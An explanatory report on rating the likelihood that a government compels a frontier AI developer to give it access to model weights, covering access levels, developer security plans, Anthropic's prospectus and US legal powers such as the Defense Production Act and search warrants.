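# Rating the risk that a state compels access to frontier AI model weights

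## What state-compelled access to model weights means

State-compelled access to model weights occurs when a company gives a government access to the core file of an artificial intelligence (AI) model because the government orders it to, or credibly threatens to issue such an order. The company may be the model's developer or a host, such as a cloud provider with a copy in its data centre. The question arises mainly for frontier models, the most capable of their time, which few companies can build and which governments have begun to treat as a matter of national security. Rating the risk means estimating the likelihood of such access over a definite period. Whether access by a company's own state would be harmful is a separate question and should not affect the estimate.

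### Weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Training gradually adjusts the numbers inside the function to improve its outputs. The weights are the final values of those numbers, and for a frontier model they take up terabytes of storage.

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, describes the weights file as the combined result of a model's expensive inputs, which are computing power, training data and improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs far less, which RAND estimated at the time to be under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). To run the model, whoever has the file needs only computers and the architecture (the arrangement of calculations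 that uses the weights), and RAND notes that they might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. They can then use the model out of the developer's sight and train it further, for instance to remove its refusals of dangerous requests.

Weights are also easier to single out than the rest of what a developer knows. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with techniques and design know-how, which are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights are a discrete digital object that a company can keep on secured servers. This makes them easier to protect, but also easier for an official to demand, since an order can name one file and a handful of engineers can carry it out.

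Once a developer hands over a copy of its model weights, it cannot undo the transfer. A state may promise to delete its copy and may keep the promise, but the developer cannot check, and even a returned disk doesn't show that no other copies exist. RAND counts at least one leading model, arguably two, as "irreversibly leaked", based on press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that developers lose control of weights they deliberately publish. A copy held by a ministry is less exposed than one on the open internet, since the state has its own reasons to guard it, and the copy's value falls as newer models appear. In either case, the developer can no longer monitor, correct or switch off that copy, as it could if outsiders only sent queries to a model on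 its own servers.

### Compulsion, theft, contract and shutdown

Most published work on the security of weights concerns theft. RAND's study lists 38 ways of stealing them, from unpatched software to bribery, and its analysis of states mostly assumes a foreign one working in secret. The defences it leads to, such as encryption, restricted interfaces and staff vetting, do little against an order to the people who hold the keys. RAND acknowledges that companies will have a significantly harder time where intelligence services have a history of using state power domestically. Its list also partly covers compulsion. One entry, "organizationally approved access", covers cases where a company's executives cooperate, and gives the example of Carnivore, a wiretap tool that the FBI used under court authorisation. Another is military takeover. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke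 into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. This was compulsion without a legal order, and a rater should decide beforehand whether a junta counts as "the state" on the day it seizes power.

Voluntary handover under contract is harder to distinguish from compulsion. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* reports that in May 2026 the three companies agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, evaluate new models with safeguards reduced or disabled. The companies formally consented, but Engadget's writer was not surprised that they signed, given how the government had treated Anthropic, which had refused some of its terms. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a presidential order of June 2026 that set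 up a voluntary 30-day channel for access before release, and adds that several executives reportedly believe the government now expects them to use it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system, whose framework the administration had not published.

A workable test is what the developer could expect if it refused. Access is voluntary if the developer would lose a sale, as it might with any customer. If the state would use a power that no ordinary customer has, or has signalled that it might, the access is compelled even if no order ever arrives. The Pentagon, for example, threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 US statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the threat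 only had to be credible enough to change the company's behaviour, so a formal order may be unnecessary. The test will not settle every case, because the private conversation that would decide it seldom becomes public. A rater can therefore give two likelihoods, one for formal orders alone and one that includes pressure.

Orders that restrict or shut down a model are often confused with compelled access, but they are a different kind of event. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, or letting any foreign person use them, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not filter out foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks later a second letter exempted certain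 trusted partners from the rule for Mythos. Nothing in the original directive, as Mondaq describes it, required Anthropic to give the government a copy of the weights, an account or a chance to inspect the models. Much the same holds for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*, the government approved access customer by customer during a preview, which it could do without possessing the model.

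Such orders are still relevant to a rating. Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, which is evidence that a government will use its power quickly and forcefully against a developer. But a rater who records the order as a case of access will overstate how often access has occurred.

### Five levels of access

"Access" itself covers a wide range, and a scale of five levels keeps the range in order. The examples are invented.

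| Level | What the state obtains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information about the model | A ministry orders a developer to file its safety test results and the size of its latest training run. |
| 2 | Use of the model through the developer's systems | An intelligence service demands an account that answers questions the normal terms forbid. |
| 3 | Inspection of the weights on the developer's premises | Government engineers test the file itself in the developer's secure room, and leave without it. |
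| 4 | A copy of the weights | A court orders a cloud company to write the file to drives and deliver them to the defence ministry. |
| 5 | Control of the company or its facilities | The cabinet appoints an administrator who directs the developer's staff and data centres. |

The largest step is between levels 3 and 4, because the developer can end the state's access up to level 3 but not at level 4. If the developer ends access at level 3 or below, whatever the legal consequences, the state keeps only what it has learned. The two levels can be hard to tell apart when a model runs on servers inside a government facility, as military and intelligence customers often want. A sensible rule is to rate the arrangement level 4 if the state could copy the weights file without the developer's help, whatever the contract calls it.

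A lower level of access can also substitute for a higher one. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require the freedom to read its full weights, so a state that only wants a capable model for its analysts may be content with level 2. The reasons to go further are narrower: to hide its queries from the developer, to alter the model, or to keep it running if the developer refuses or fails. A state that gets what it wants at level 2 has less reason to demand level 4, and this alone is a reason to expect the likelihoods at the two levels to differ widely.

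The Cairo Review sets out a different progression, ordered by how much say a state has over a laboratory. It runs from visibility through conditional permission and operational integration to nationalisation, with seizure as the most extreme case. It overlaps with the five levels at both ends, since visibility resembles level 1 and nationalisation is level 5, but conditional permission may give the state no access. Rozenshtein discusses forced retraining as the more extreme demand the Pentagon might make. It would burden Anthropic more than a change in contract terms, but if the retrained model stayed on the company's servers, the state would still have only level 2 access.

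A rating is ambiguous unless it names the level of access, because ordinary language does not clearly separate the levels. Moon (2026), in *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*, reported a request for models "for review". Someone who read only the headline could take "share" to mean anything from a supervised test to delivery of the whole file. Legal wording can mislead in the same way. Rozenshtein notes that a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report on model weights. Such a report is level 1 because it provides information about the weights without transferring them.

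Suppose a rater writes *p*ₖ for the probability that a given state obtains access at level *k* or higher within three years. Then *p*₁ ≥ *p*₂ ≥ *p*₃ ≥ *p*₄ ≥ *p*₅, because anything that counts towards a higher level also counts towards those below it. With invented figures, the probabilities might be 70, 30, 8, 3 and 1 per cent. A rating labelled only "government access" could then correctly give either 70 or 3 per cent for the same developer, but a reader given the first figure would move the servers and a reader given the second would do nothing. Raters can also use the ordering to check their own work, because any set of answers that makes a copy more likely than a report contains a mistake.

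### Who needs a rating

A developer needs a risk rating when it chooses where to store weights. A data centre abroad puts the weights under another government's laws, which may change after the developer has chosen. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, warns data-centre investors that a host state may change its national-security rules after they have spent the money and can no longer move the asset. Weights are easier to move than buildings, but a developer has to keep a copy in any data centre from which it serves customers, and deleting that copy after an order arrives may be an offence. Some states offer reassurance; Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope* describes Saudi plans to treat foreign computer systems as "data embassies". The developer has to judge how far that status would bind the government that granted it.

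A securities lawyer has to decide what to disclose to investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company's filing for its share offering names the Pentagon among its risks. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) lists three government actions from the prospectus: a presidential order that federal agencies stop using the company's models, a designation as a supply-chain risk, and the June export restrictions. All three cut somebody off from the models without giving the state the weights. Compelled access is a different event, so a lawyer considering whether to add it to such a list needs to estimate its likelihood separately.

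The question of state-compelled access arises when a regulator reviews a developer's security plan. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approving frontier models much as US authorities certify aircraft, with the regulator verifying agreed security measures before training starts. A plan modelled on RAND's levels of protection against theft could pass such a review without covering what staff should do when an official arrives with a valid order. The regulator may also belong to the state whose behaviour is at issue, in which case it may know more than an outside rater but be less free to publish it.

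Foreign customers can easily confuse the risk of losing access to a model with the risk of the US government obtaining a copy of it. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes a US government that seeks unfettered access to AI for its own use while curtailing foreign businesses' and governments' access to the most advanced models. A bank in another country could lose the model overnight, or it could keep the model while the US government obtained a copy and studied it for weaknesses. A second supplier protects the bank only against the loss of service.

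### The parts of a rating

A complete rating names the developer and the models it covers, and has five parts: the state, the level, the period, the likelihood and the confidence.

The state comes first because governments can compel a company in different ways. The home state is where the developer has its legal seat and management, and it can make demands of the company's directors in person. A host state is any state where a copy of the weights is stored or run, and it can make demands of whoever operates the machines. One state may be both. A single figure for "governments" doesn't show which of them accounts for the risk, so it doesn't help a developer decide where to put its servers.

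The period a rating covers needs start and end dates, because small yearly risks add up. If the risk is 1 per cent each year, independent of other years, the risk over ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent.

The likelihood should be a number or a range, starting from the track record and the base rate. The track record lists known government demands, with what each asked for, the authority behind it and the result. It includes demands that developers successfully resisted, but these don't count as access. The base rate is how often compelled access has happened in comparable cases for a given amount of exposure. As a hypothetical example, if 10 developers had each been observed for four years and two had given up a copy of their weights, the base rate would be two in 40 developer-years, or 5 per cent per developer per year.

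Confidence describes the evidence behind an estimate and is separate from the likelihood itself. Two raters may both estimate 3 per cent, one from decades of published court orders and the other from a guess about a secret programme. The second rater should revise that estimate much further when a new fact comes to light.

A complete rating, with invented details, might read: "There is a 3 per cent chance (range 1 to 8 per cent) that State A, the developer's home state, will use an order or credible threat to obtain a copy of the weights of any of the developer's frontier models, or greater access, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029. Confidence is low because there is no known case at this level, and secrecy law could conceal one."

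To produce such a statement, the rater first lists the legal and practical powers of each state that could matter. The rater then lists every place where a copy of the weights exists, including backups and cloud hosts, which often adds states to the first list. Next, the rater collects the record of past demands, noting the level of each, before making any estimate, so that a figure already in mind does not influence which cases seem relevant. The rater then bases the estimate on both the record and the powers, and states it in the five-part form. Whenever a new statute, a new data centre abroad or a newly disclosed demand changes one of these lists, the rater returns to that list and revises the rating.

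## What developers and regulators have published about this risk

Developers and regulators have published no ready-made estimate of this risk. Their security plans deal mainly with theft. Anthropic's share prospectus covers in more detail what the US government might do to the company, but it is a list of possible harms, and companies have little reason under American securities law to say how likely each one is.

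### Security plans built around theft

RAND's 2024 study listed 38 routes to the weights, including executives' cooperation and military takeover. It also proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5), which later work has borrowed. RAND defines each security level by the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop. These levels are separate from the five levels of access used for ratings.

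| Security level | Attackers a system at this level could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those institutions in their top-priority operations |

The scale measures how well a developer can resist attacks. A developer at SL4 could expect to stop most routine operations by a major intelligence service, but its grade doesn't indicate how often such a service will try. The grade also doesn't indicate whether the developer could resist a lawful order. For example, a developer might require two engineers to approve any copy of the weights. If the chief executive receives an order and tells two engineers to comply, the state gets its copy even though the control worked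 as designed.

RAND expected that a developer would need help from the national security community to reach SL5. Such help makes theft by a foreign service less likely, but it may also place the home government's staff or equipment inside the developer's building, making levels 3 and 4 easier for that government to reach. A rater should therefore not lower the estimate for the home state just because a developer has a high security grade.

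The large developers' safety frameworks take a similar approach to RAND's. In these public policies, companies set capability thresholds and promise stronger protection for models that cross them. The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties its thresholds to security levels that are aligned with RAND's and meant to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of weights. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires security controls for models that reach its "High" or "Critical" thresholds.

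Anthropic has been more explicit about which attackers it means to stop. In the security standard it applied from May 2025 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company committed to guarding against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees and state hacking programmes that attack indiscriminately. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic in particular. The standard also doesn't cover an order from the US government, and extending it to every foreign intelligence service wouldn't change that, because such an order isn't hacking. Companies revise these policies often, so a rater should check the scope of the version in force on the date of the rating.

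Developers can voluntarily use the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The security part covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft of the model. Each signatory sets a security goal that identifies the attackers it intends to stop, including at least non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers it expects.

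Whether compelled access is covered depends largely on the word "unauthorised". A company authorises access if its board complies with a court order, but not if soldiers carry off a server, although the state may regard the seizure as legal. A developer that expected a demand from a host state could name that state in its security goal, since the category of other expected attackers is open-ended. But a developer could also meet the minimum without considering any government's legal powers.

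These plans are still useful to a rater because they contain facts about who could carry out an order. If a foreign data centre holds only encrypted weights, and the keys stay in the developer's home state, an order to the data centre's operator may produce a file that nobody there can read. The encryption does not protect the weights from the home state, which can order the people with the keys to use them. The rater has to adjust for this difference state by state, since a single security grade cannot reflect it.

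### Government action in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's Form S-1 became public on 26 October 2026. A company files this registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the American public. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risk factors.

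Several of these risk factors concern the US government. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that Anthropic warned that actions like the June export restrictions could occur again. The company gets less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue from government agency contracts, so losing federal sales would matter little by itself. It is more concerned that official hostility could spread to commercial customers and partners. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also tells investors its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

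None of this is a warning that the government will take the weights. "Disproportionate regulatory action" could mean an order for a copy of them, but it could also mean a fine, a licence requirement or an investigation, so a rater could not assign the phrase to any of the five levels.

Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's IPO filing, the Pentagon suggested it could invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. This is the closest item to compelled access, though it would be a level 2 demand, for wider use of the models. Freedom Bunker is a minor outlet, so the claim needs confirming in the filing.

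Anthropic warns more directly about theft in its IPO filing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes a passage about hackers who might gain access to proprietary information, including information about the company's models. Anthropic names nation-states, state-sponsored actors and insiders as possible sources of the threat, and adds that outsiders could pressure employees into sharing sensitive data. Such pressure resembles compulsion, but it bypasses the company. A rater should count it as compelled access only if a state uses its official powers to make the employee hand over the weights.

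### Nationalisation and the two controlling shares

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's prospectus covers nationalisation. Nolan picked out five risks from the filing on the day of its release, one of them under a heading that refers to "possible nationalization". Two weeks later, Porcaro (2026) wrote in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the filing "may be missing" the risk that the US government might try to seize control of the company. Both could be right if the prospectus mentions nationalisation in general terms but not the method Porcaro describes. The wording may also have changed, since Porcaro cites an amended version. Neither reports a probability from Anthropic, and Porcaro says only that a seizure may be unlikely any time soon.

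Porcaro's method shows how a developer's ownership structure could affect the likelihood of level 5 access. It starts with an imaginary company that has 100 million identical shares at $2 each. The US Constitution lets the government take private property if it pays just compensation, so taking the whole company would cost about $200 million. Taking 51 per cent of the shares would also give the government control, and would cost only $102 million.

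Anthropic's structure separates control from ownership much more sharply. A trust will hold a single Class T share, which lets it appoint a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders will hold a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the voting power. Neither share carries a claim on Anthropic's economic value, all or nearly all of which belongs to the other shareholders. A government that took both shares would in effect control Anthropic. Porcaro argues that the compensation it owed, though probably not zero, might be far below the target valuation of $1.4 trillion.

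The ordinary shareholders would still own their shares and might struggle to show what the government had taken from them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may pursue a stated public purpose even when this does not maximise returns, and the filing warns investors that the trust may act against their economic interests. Porcaro still expects lawsuits and a market reaction, and thinks engineers might leave. He also thinks a court might be sceptical of such a novel seizure, and that it could fail if the president attempted it without approval from Congress.

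Control could be cheaper than the company's valuation suggests, but a low price does not by itself give a government a reason to take control. Officials who wanted only a copy of the weights would probably find it simpler to order the company to hand over the file than to have a constitutional fight over its board. The price matters more if they want to direct what the company builds next, or if the company has already refused lesser demands. A rater could therefore raise the level 5 estimate somewhat because of the share structure, with little change to level 4.

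Control is also concentrated at other developers, so their ratings on this factor may not differ much. Porcaro notes that Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta's stock but controls 61 per cent of the votes. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI holds 26 per cent of the company's stock and appoints its entire board.

### Why securities law produces lists

Boston 25 News points out that any company starting to sell shares must disclose potential risks. Securities and Exchange Commission rules require the company to describe the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky, but not to give the probability of each. The Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a registration statement that omits a material fact, so the company's lawyers have a strong incentive to include a remote danger and almost none to omit it.

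Likelihood still affects which risks a company discloses. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If a seizure would halve the value of a company worth $1.4 trillion, a 1 per cent chance of seizure represents an expected loss of 0.01 × $700 billion, or $7 billion, which many investors would want to know about. A prospectus can therefore include a risk because it is likely, because it would be ruinous, or both, and it uses the same word, "could", in every case.

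A company also has good reason not to publish the figure. If it wrote "2 per cent" and the event happened, investors could argue that the company knew the number was too low. Someone at the company may therefore have an estimate even if it publishes none. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. The passages she quotes from the filing on the same subject describe only what AI systems "could" do.

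The length of the list is not a reliable measure of danger. SpaceX's risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, by Boston 25 News' count, or about 15 per cent at most, while Anthropic's took up 28 per cent. The difference could reflect real risk, but it could equally reflect more cautious lawyers or a company more inclined to discuss catastrophe. Jay Ritter, a scholar of share offerings quoted by CBS News, notes that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

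A prospectus is better evidence about the past. US courts have found some warnings misleading because a company described something as merely possible when it had already happened, so a developer that had received a large, public demand for its weights would have good reason to disclose it. A filing that mentions no such demand is weak evidence that none occurred, because a gag order could also explain the omission, or the company may have judged that a demand it resisted or settled quietly was not material.

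### A taxonomy that grades severity

*Who Governs the Machine?*, by the researchers Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), proposes a taxonomy of 37 kinds of machine identity risk in eight domains. Machine identity means the accounts, keys and credentials that software, including AI agents, uses to gain access to other systems. The risks that the taxonomy grades for severity include state demands for the designs of AI systems.

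Kurtz and Krawiecka ground each kind of risk in documented incidents, recognition by regulators, practitioner data on prevalence, and threat intelligence. These are reasonable grounds for including a risk in a taxonomy, but they are uneven evidence of how often a state compels a frontier developer. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, whose losses they put at $5.4 billion to $10 billion, shows that a failure can happen and how costly it can be, but it is little evidence of frequency without a count of the occasions when nothing failed. The prevalence data come closest to a rate, but the paper covers organisations in general, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models and a state has quite different reasons to approach them.

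Kurtz and Krawiecka's threat model for foreign states is also mainly about intrusion. They discuss the state-linked hacking groups Silk Typhoon, Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, as well as North Korean identity fraud. Their discussion of conflicts between EU, US and Chinese rules is more relevant to legal demands. A company caught in such a conflict may have to break one government's law to obey another's. This adds to the legal risk of complying with a demand, though the state that issued it may press just as hard.

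A rater who wants to use a severity grade has to check whether it already includes likelihood. Many risk schemes score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, so a catastrophic event that almost never happens and a trivial event that happens constantly both score 5. The rater can't recover the likelihood from that score alone. If a grade measures severity only, a "critical" risk might have a yearly probability of one in five or one in 5,000.

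### What a rater has to supply

Security plans and the prospectus both start from harm to the company or the public, so a rater has to translate them into questions about a state and what it might obtain. For example, Anthropic warns that actions like the June export restrictions could occur again. The state is clearly the United States, but the warning does not specify a level of access or a period. A rater could answer a more specific question, such as whether the US government will use an order or a credible threat to obtain a copy of the weights of any Anthropic frontier model between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029.

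The evidence for an answer (each state's legal powers and the track record) has to come from elsewhere. Severity can go in a separate column for whoever decides how to respond, since an event may otherwise look more probable just because it is frightening.

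## Which United States powers could reach model weights

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are all based in the United States, so its powers affect nearly every rating of a frontier developer. For each power, a rater needs to know what the government can demand, the highest level of access it could plausibly gain, who must approve the power's use, and how quickly a court could stop it. Speed matters more here than in most disputes with a government, because a court cannot reliably undo a handover of weights that has already happened.

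Congress created most of these powers long before language models existed, with things like steel, telephone records and patents in mind. Whether they cover model weights therefore depends largely on how broadly a judge would read the old wording.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The DPA's main power to compel is in Title I, at 50 U.S.C. 4511(a), and Rozenshtein divides it into two parts. The first, priority, lets the president require a company to perform a defence contract ahead of its other work. For an AI developer, this would put the government's queries at the front of the queue for the same product that every customer buys. Agencies regularly use priority orders, including for software and IT services, and Rozenshtein regards the authority as well established. Priority gives the government level 2 access on the developer's usual terms.

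The other part covers compelled contracts and allocation. The president can require anyone he finds capable to accept and perform a contract. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government used this allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that presidents have barely used it since. Courts have therefore had few chances to define its limits.

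No judge has to approve a DPA order. A 2012 executive order delegates the president's Title I powers to department heads. The Commerce Department runs the priority rating system for most industrial goods, and the Pentagon places orders through it. A company ordinarily has 15 working days to accept or reject a rated order, or 10 if the order carries the more urgent of the two ratings. Wilfully refusing to do what Title I requires is a crime punishable by up to one year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term could influence the executive who decides whether to comply.

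A company can lawfully turn down some rated orders. Under 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), it may refuse if:

- the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment;
- the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform;
- the item is one it makes only for its own use, and it has filled no order for it in the past two years;
- the buyer, other than the US government, makes the item itself;
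- acceptance would break another Commerce Department rule or order issued under the same powers.

These grounds protect a company only until the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) mentions a further condition, that the president must find the material in question "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence. But section 4511(b) requires this finding for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, so an order to one developer for one copy of a file would probably not need it.

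The phrase "national defence" is not much of a limit either. According to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), the administration put $42 million of DPA money into a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York in October 2026, relying on a presidential finding that gas capacity was critical to defence operations. This shows how readily the administration finds a defence purpose, but it is weak evidence that a president would compel a developer, because the money came under Title III, which subsidises companies and does not compel them.

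Section 4555, in Title VII, lets the government demand reports and records, take sworn testimony and inspect a company's premises or property, as far as needed to administer the act or study the industrial base. President Biden's 2023 reporting rules for AI developers, a level 1 demand, relied on this title. The power to inspect property might also allow level 3 access, in which government engineers examine the weights file in the developer's building, but no administration is known to have tried this. Officials would first have to define the purpose of the inspection and establish that no other agency already held adequate data.

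### Existing products and new ones

Rozenshtein's February 2026 analysis of the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic depends on whether the government is asking for a product the company already makes. Agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency have taken the view that the Defense Production Act can force a company to supply things it does not ordinarily make. Baker replies that the Act's text does not go that far, and that Congress should have made such a power explicit if it intended one.

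The major questions doctrine supports Baker's narrower reading. Under it, courts expect clear words from Congress before accepting that the executive has a power of vast economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had just used the doctrine to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. He concedes that the DPA is openly meant for directing the economy, so Congress plainly authorised some compulsion. But he thinks a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products.

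He applies this to two possible demands. The milder one would be for Anthropic's model Claude without the contract terms that forbid certain uses. The government could argue that this is the same product on different terms, since the weights and capabilities would not change, and cite the allocation power's wording about conditions. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service, that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, and that the regulation protects regular terms of sale. Charlie Bullock, who had earlier analysed how the DPA applies to AI, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk", while Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation wording favours the government.

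A more extreme demand would be to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, although the government could point out that the Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. An order to retrain also raises a First Amendment question, because the amendment protects companies from having to express views they reject. If a developer's training choices are editorial choices, an order to reverse them might be compelled speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle extends.

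Bullock expects that a company would comply under protest to avoid the criminal penalties and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. A court can sometimes grant one within days.

### A DPA order for a copy of the weights

Rozenshtein does not discuss an order to hand over a copy of the weights, and no known court ruling addresses one. The following is an inference from his analysis, the statute and the regulation.

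A copy of the weights falls between his two cases. The file already exists, so nobody would have to train anything, and the government could argue that it only wants an existing item delivered. But most frontier developers sell access to a model and keep the file. The regulation gives such a developer two grounds for refusal: that it does not supply the item, and that it made the item only for its own use, which fits weights closely.

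Both grounds could be weaker if the developer has licensed the weights to another company or installed them on a customer's servers within the past two years, because the government can then argue that the developer already supplies copies. A rater should therefore find out who else has received the weights and on what terms. The Commerce Department could also issue a direction setting the grounds aside, perhaps on the same day as the order. The developer would then have to argue about the statute itself.

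Allocation looks like the government's better route under the statute. The DPA defines materials to include products and technical information ancillary to their use, and a judge might find that a weights file counts as either. The developer's best reply is that Congress treated taking property as a separate power. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that the original DPA had a Title II, which covered requisition and which Congress allowed to expire in 1953. If Title I already let the president take whatever he needed, Title II would have been largely redundant. The government would answer that buying a copy isn't requisition, because the developer keeps the original.

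The major questions doctrine would probably help the developer more here than in a dispute over contract terms, because the order would transfer the central asset of a company that may be worth more than a trillion dollars. The First Amendment would help less, because copying a file does not change what the model outputs to the public and so is harder to describe as forcing the company to express anything.

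Bullock's procedure would not work for an order to hand over a copy of the weights, because complying first, even under protest, would give the government the copy in dispute. The developer would have to refuse, at the risk of prosecution, until a judge decided whether to suspend the order. The judge would consider the developer's chance of winning, irreparable harm to the developer, the balance of hardship and the public interest. Irreparable harm would be easy to show. On the other factors, courts often defer to the military, as the Supreme Court did in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008) when it lifted restrictions on the Navy's use of sonar in training.

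A rater can estimate the chance of an order separately from the chance that a court blocks it. To use invented figures, if there is a 5 per cent chance of an order during the period and a 50 per cent chance that a court would block it before the handover, the chance of access by this route is 2.5 per cent.

### Whether the DPA is in force

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Rozenshtein gave the then-correct expiry date of September 2026. Congress has since moved it to 11 December 2026 through section 2004 of a stopgap funding bill, printed in the Congressional Record for 1 September (GovInfo). President Trump signed the bill the next day, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Titles I and VII were therefore still in force at the end of November 2026.

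CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported on 30 November that another stopgap funding bill appeared inevitable and that the White House had proposed terms that could run through 31 March. A funding law extends the DPA only if it includes a clause for that purpose, so anyone rating the risk after 11 December needs to check for one.

Lapses in the Defense Production Act have been rare, and a lapse might not fully protect some developers that already hold government contracts. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 through August 1991 and from October through November 2025. Those two lapses lasted about 13 months in total, or just under 3 per cent of the 40 years. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a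 law firm's alert, explains that agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse, but can arguably still place rated orders under certain contracts they have already awarded.

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few sections of the act that never expire. One of them, section 4557, protects companies from damages claims over acts that result from complying with a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A board that feared lawsuits from shareholders or customers would have less reason to resist an order.

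Congress may also narrow Title I. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the DPA to 2031 but let the president use the priorities power only for a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but the Congressional Research Service noted that it had no Senate companion as of mid-August. The bill expires if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. If it became law, a rater should lower the estimate only slightly, because a president can declare a national emergency by signing a declaration, and dozens of national emergencies are already in effect.

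### Warrants and subpoenas

Criminal investigators can use an older power, the search warrant. Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a judge can issue a warrant for evidence of a crime if investigators show probable cause, and the rule expressly allows them to copy electronic data. The Supreme Court held in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978) that the owner need not be a suspect. A prosecutor who believed that an engineer had stolen a rival's weights, or that a developer had illegally exported its own, could obtain a copy with a warrant, which is level 4.

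The judge issues the warrant before the search, after hearing only from the government. The company usually learns of the warrant when agents arrive, and the agents already have the file by the time the company can ask a court to order its return. But the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe what agents may take, and a warrant is meant to gather evidence for a case, so it is poorly suited to an intelligence agency that wants to run the model every day. A copy in an evidence room still counts as level 4, but a rater should say whether the estimate includes this outcome, since a developer may care much less about it.

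Investigators can also serve a warrant on a cloud host. The Stored Communications Act lets them obtain files that a customer keeps with a provider, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 extended this to files the provider controls on servers abroad. Under Justice Department guidance from 2017, prosecutors should approach a business customer directly where practical.

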